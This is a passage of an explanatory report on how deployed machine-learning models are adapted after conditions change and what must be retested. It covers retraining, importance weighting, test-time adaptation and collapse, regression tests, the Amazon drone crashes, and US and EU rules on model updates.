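Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

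The share of needed treatments missed was 13 points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only 2 points higher among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues caution that the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

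## How are models adapted after deployment, and what must be tested again?

A lasting change in conditions, such as a new hospital or a whole winter, usually calls for adaptation, which means changing the model itself. The main methods require either labelled examples from the new site, unlabelled inputs from it, or the system's own experience there.

### Retraining on labelled local data

The most direct method is to label inputs from the new site and continue training on them, as Maven's team did in its first deployment. The gains can be large. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After training on the MIMIC database of American patients, the model had an AUC of 0.489 in Amsterdam, no better than guessing. Retraining it on Amsterdam's records raised the AUC to 0.974.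 Retraining only the final layers gave 0.926, so the part that follows a patient's measurements over time also had to change. The scores appear to cover the period close to the outcome, when deaths are easier to predict.

Most of the work in adapting a model is labelling the data. When Fergus retrained a wildlife model on a tenth of the British training pictures, retraining took about 22 minutes and used less than 4 GB of memory on one graphics processor. Labelling can take far longer. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that finds self-harm cases in the notes nurses write when patients reach an emergency department. The model's score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 at the Melbourne hospital that supplied its training data to 0.78 at a regional hospital. Experts need up to 20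 hours to label 1,000 notes, and only 1.7% of the regional hospital's notes describe self-harm, so finding each case takes up to 1.2 hours. At that rate, labelling one year of notes would take about 630 hours.

Careless retraining can make a model worse, as it did at 20 of the wildlife cameras that Jeon and colleagues studied. They trace much of the damage to unbalanced data, because two species account for about 71% of the pictures at a typical camera. Their better method, which more than made up the loss, makes two changes:

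- It leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which protects what the model already knows.
- During training, it multiplies each species' score by the number of pictures of that species. Common species get a head start, so the model has to learn stronger evidence for the rare ones. In use, the head start disappears.

Either change alone gained less than one point over ordinary retraining in a test on 20 cameras, but the two together gained much more.

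The operator also has to decide when to retrain. Jeon and colleagues studied eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, stopping the model's updates at different points and testing it on the periods that followed. Average accuracy was 76% with no updates, 73% when updates stopped after the first quarter of the periods, and 83% when they stopped after three-quarters. The test periods differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a few early updates can be worse than none. The researchers also tried to use the model's confidence to predict whether the next update would help, and did little better than guessing. A drift alarm may therefore be a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't show that retraining will improve the model.

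### Reweighting old data

If nobody can label data from the new site, engineers can give more weight to the old examples that resemble it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this method, called importance weighting, to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. The weight of an input x is:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

As *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) sets out, the old density cancels:

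Σ P_old(x) × w(x) × loss(x) = Σ P_new(x) × loss(x)

Minimising the weighted loss on old data therefore minimises the expected loss at the new site. This requires only unlabelled inputs from the new site, but it assumes pure covariate shift. If the correct answers for the same inputs have also changed, reweighting the old data won't correct its labels.

The detector described at the start had snow in 2% of its training frames, but 80% of frames at the new site have snow. Suppose its developers can choose between two settings. The first is right on 95% of frames without snow and 50% of frames with it, while the second is right on 85% and 80%. On the old data, the first setting is more accurate, at 94% versus 85%. When each snowy frame is weighted by 0.80/0.02 = 40 and each other frame by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, the second is more accurate, at 81% versus 59%. Reweighting therefore gains 22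 points in this invented example. A large network that can learn both conditions well would probably gain less, because improving its accuracy on snow wouldn't require lowering its accuracy on other frames.

Reweighting also makes the data noisier. A common measure of how much information remains is:

effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 training frames, 20 of them with snow, this gives about 31. The detector's performance in snow would depend almost entirely on those 20 frames. If the old data contained no snow, the ratio would be infinite and there would be nothing to reweight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* points out that much of the theory assumes the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known, both of which are often untrue in practice.

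### Test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, the model changes itself during use, without labels or the original training data. The best-known method is Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It works on the normalisation layers of an image network, which process each feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Tent then repeats the following steps:

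1. It replaces μ and σ with values from the current batch of images.
2. The network makes its predictions, and Tent calculates their average entropy, H = −Σ p ln(p), where p is the probability of each class.
3. It adjusts γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, and uses the new values on the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A split of 60% to 40% between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a split of 95% to 5% has 0.20. By lowering entropy, Tent pushes the model towards confident answers. This often helps because confident answers are more likely to be right. The scales and shifts it adjusts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, which limits how far the model can move from its original training.

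Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on small photographs with 15 types of distortion at five strengths. Average accuracy rose by 13.3 points. Replacing μ and σ alone raised it by 12.2 points, so most of the gain came from the first step and little from minimizing entropy. The gain was 28 points for image noise but only 5 for the group that includes artificial snow, frost and fog. Tent made the model less accurate in a few of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes, such as slightly brighter pictures, on which the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

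### Robots that learn from their own driving

A ground robot can label terrain for its own training, because it senses the ground it travels over. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on Spot, a four-legged robot, and Husky, a wheeled one. A small network summarises the robot's vibration, motion and motor signals and compares them with signals from five minutes on smooth ground. The more similar they are, the higher the terrain scores. The system then finds the same patch of ground in earlier camera images, and a second network learns to predict the score from appearance, so the robot can judge ground before reaching it.

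The researchers measured the effort of a route by its length and the average motor current on each terrain. In one area, Spot's planned routes took 30% less effort than the shortest ones. The best competing method did almost as well there, but in a second area Spot's routes took 15% less effort than the closest competitor's.

Scores learned by one robot may be wrong for another. Husky rolls over low branches in a forest, while Spot's legs get stuck in them, so the two robots need different scores for the same image. This is a concept shift caused by changing the robot.

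*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on labels from driving with models trained on labels from people. The model trained on human labels did best on a standard set of labelled images. But on a real route of about 1.1 km, a person had to intervene seven times with that model and three times with the best model trained on driving data. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The test covered only one route on one day. The driving data had been recorded earlier by an all-terrain vehicle, so the models did not learn during the trial.

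### Forgetting last summer

A model that adapts to new conditions can lose its ability to handle the old ones. Suppose the delivery robot judges ground only by how pale it is, and keeps one estimate of how hard pale ground is to cross, from 0 (easy) to 1 (impassable). After each run over pale ground, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (felt difficulty − old estimate)

In summer, pale ground is dry gravel with a difficulty of 0.1, and the robot's estimate settles at that value. In winter, pale ground is snow with a difficulty of 0.9, and after 100 winter runs the estimate is about 0.9. When summer returns, the robot treats gravel as if it were snow. It would need about 40 runs on gravel to bring the estimate below 0.2, but it now avoids pale ground, so it may never make those runs.

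The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier conditions into each update. Replay alone would not be enough here, because with equal numbers of summer and winter examples, the estimate would settle at 0.5, which is wrong in both seasons. The robot also needs an input that distinguishes gravel from snow, such as texture or air temperature.

Richer models have such inputs, and replay can help them a great deal. Hindel and colleagues trained their system on 11 terrains one after another, then measured how much its map of terrain difficulty overlapped with a correct one. The overlap was 8% without replay and 33% with it. For replay, the system stored only 200 compact image features, though 20 were too few to cover the variety of terrain.

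Operators can also keep last winter's model and bring it back when winter returns. Jeon and colleagues note that the coming month at a camera may resemble an earlier season more than the month just past. They found that choosing the best saved version for each period could improve accuracy, but they used labels from that same period to choose it, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

### Learning from errors, and collapse

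Tent lowers entropy whether or not the model's answer is right. If a network is 60% sure that a snow-covered truck is a building, Tent can lower the entropy by making it 95% sure. The next snowy truck is then more likely to get the same wrong label. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Adaptation raised its error rate from 71% to 80%.

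Over a long period, these errors can accumulate until the model gives the same few answers to every input, which researchers call collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested for collapse with streams of 7.5 million images in which one distortion gradually faded into another, as fog might turn to rain. They also used an older test a tenth as long. Their own deliberately simple method adapts the model in much the same way as the others, but restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches.

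| Method | Accuracy, shorter stream | Accuracy, long stream (easy) | Accuracy, long stream (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which also keeps parameters near their original values | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
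| Periodic reset | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

On the shorter stream, ETA was more than twice as accurate as the unadapted model, so a developer could reasonably have approved it. On the medium long stream, ETA was almost always wrong. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in Tent over 256 batches, but that is reassuring only for deployments of that length. EATA was the only earlier method with learned updates that stayed more accurate than the unadapted model on these streams, and even EATA became less accurate than the unadapted model when Press and colleagues used a different type of network.

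*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues against resetting a model at fixed intervals because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and no single interval suits every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when its predictions became concentrated on fewer classes than usual, starting with the layers nearest the output. They then tested it on the same four distortions 20 times over, much as seasons repeat. Accuracy was about 36% in both the first and last rounds with periodic resets, but rose from 36% to 43% with selective resets, so the selectively reset model kept some of what it had learned.

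### Why an update partly voids earlier tests

Test results describe the version that engineers tested. If an update changes only a little, some of the old evidence still counts, and comparing the two versions on the same inputs shows how much. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong too, or where it makes a new mistake, so:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of new mistakes

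Suppose earlier trials put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the old version's error rate. The team then runs both versions on 3,000 independent recordings from the same conditions and finds no new mistakes, meaning recordings that only the new version gets wrong. By the rule of three, the rate of new mistakes is at most 0.1%, also with 95% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the new version's error rate is at most 1.1% at that confidence level. The team has to check only the recordings on which the versions disagree, because they disagree wherever there is a new mistake.

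This argument works for a detector's answers to fixed inputs, but less well for a robot's behaviour, because a different steering decision changes the robot's later inputs. It also gives little help with test-time adaptation, where the model changes after every batch. The team then has to test the adaptation process itself, on streams as long and varied as those it will process after deployment.

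A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. For the delivery robot, the operator could run one as follows:

1. Set aside labelled recordings from every terrain and season in which the robot has worked, including every known failure, and never train on them.
2. Run the old and new versions on all of them.
3. Compare the results for each condition separately, and hold the release if any condition gets worse by more than an agreed amount.
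4. Repeat some physical runs in each condition, since recordings can't test steering or braking.
5. Add failures from service to the collection. A tester posted with the users could record these.

The table gives invented results for an update after the robot's first winter, with 300 recordings per condition.

| Condition | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
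| Dry path, summer | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Wet leaves, autumn | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Snow, winter | 60 | 21 | 4 |

The overall error rate falls from 8.7% to 5.3%, so a team that checked only the average would approve the update. But the error rate on dry summer paths rises from 2% to 5%. The operator could release the new version for the winter and keep the old one for summer, or retrain with more summer examples. If the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the test recordings gradually become part of the training process, so the team should replace some of them regularly.

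### Amazon's drones in the rain

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed four minutes apart while flying in light rain at the company's test range in Oregon. Both cut power to their propellers in midair, the first at 217 feet and the second at 183 feet, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). Faulty readings from the drones' lidar, a laser distance sensor, had caused the software to register a landing, according to a fuller version of the report in Claims Journal (2025). The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain.

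An earlier model also had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Amazon had removed them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. People familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash* reports that Amazon paused deliveries in Texas and Arizona on 17 January 2025 to change the software, but said the crashes were not the main reason.

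Any safe flights in rain before the update tested the old software, and any by the earlier model tested a drone that had a backup. Replaying old lidar recordings might also have missed the fault if the update changed how the sensors produced their readings. Amazon needed to fly the new version in real rain, and it did so at a test range. The failures there destroyed two drones but happened away from customers' homes.

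### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can also make what users have learned about a model's errors out of date. Suppose a detector is right on every frame without snow and wrong on the 20% of frames with snow. Its users have noticed this, so they judge the snowy frames themselves, with 90% accuracy. Their combined accuracy with the detector is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90%, or 98%. An update then raises the detector's own accuracy from 80% to 85% but spreads its errors evenly over all frames. Until the users notice the change, they still trust the detector on frames without snow and judge the snowy ones themselves. The combined accuracy falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 90%, or 86%.

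In an experiment reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019), people worked with an AI for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. When the new version made errors in different places, the team did worse than with no update, because people had to learn the new pattern. The team improved when the new version's errors were compatible with what people had learned.

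Developers can train a new version for compatibility with the old one by penalizing mistakes that the old version did not make, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to each user to improve this trade-off, but the benefit varied widely between users. An easier step is to tell users where the new version fails, which a regression test broken down by condition would already show. Test-time adaptation makes this difficult because the pattern of errors may change before anyone has learned it.

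### Rules on updates in the United States and the European Union

Regulators have to decide which updates need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new application for each, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

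A hospital alert system's predetermined change control plan might, for example, allow yearly retraining on local patients' data if the new version passes a fixed test at every site. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally binding.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, such as one used in medical devices or hiring. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's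 life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

As of December 2026, these high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, the trade association Leaseurope reports. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

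Both sets of rules mainly cover changes to the system. But accuracy may fall as much as after a bad update when a hospital's patients change, or when a second hospital starts using the same software for the same purpose, even though nobody has modified the software. Monitoring has to catch those cases. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but this request places no duty on manufacturers.
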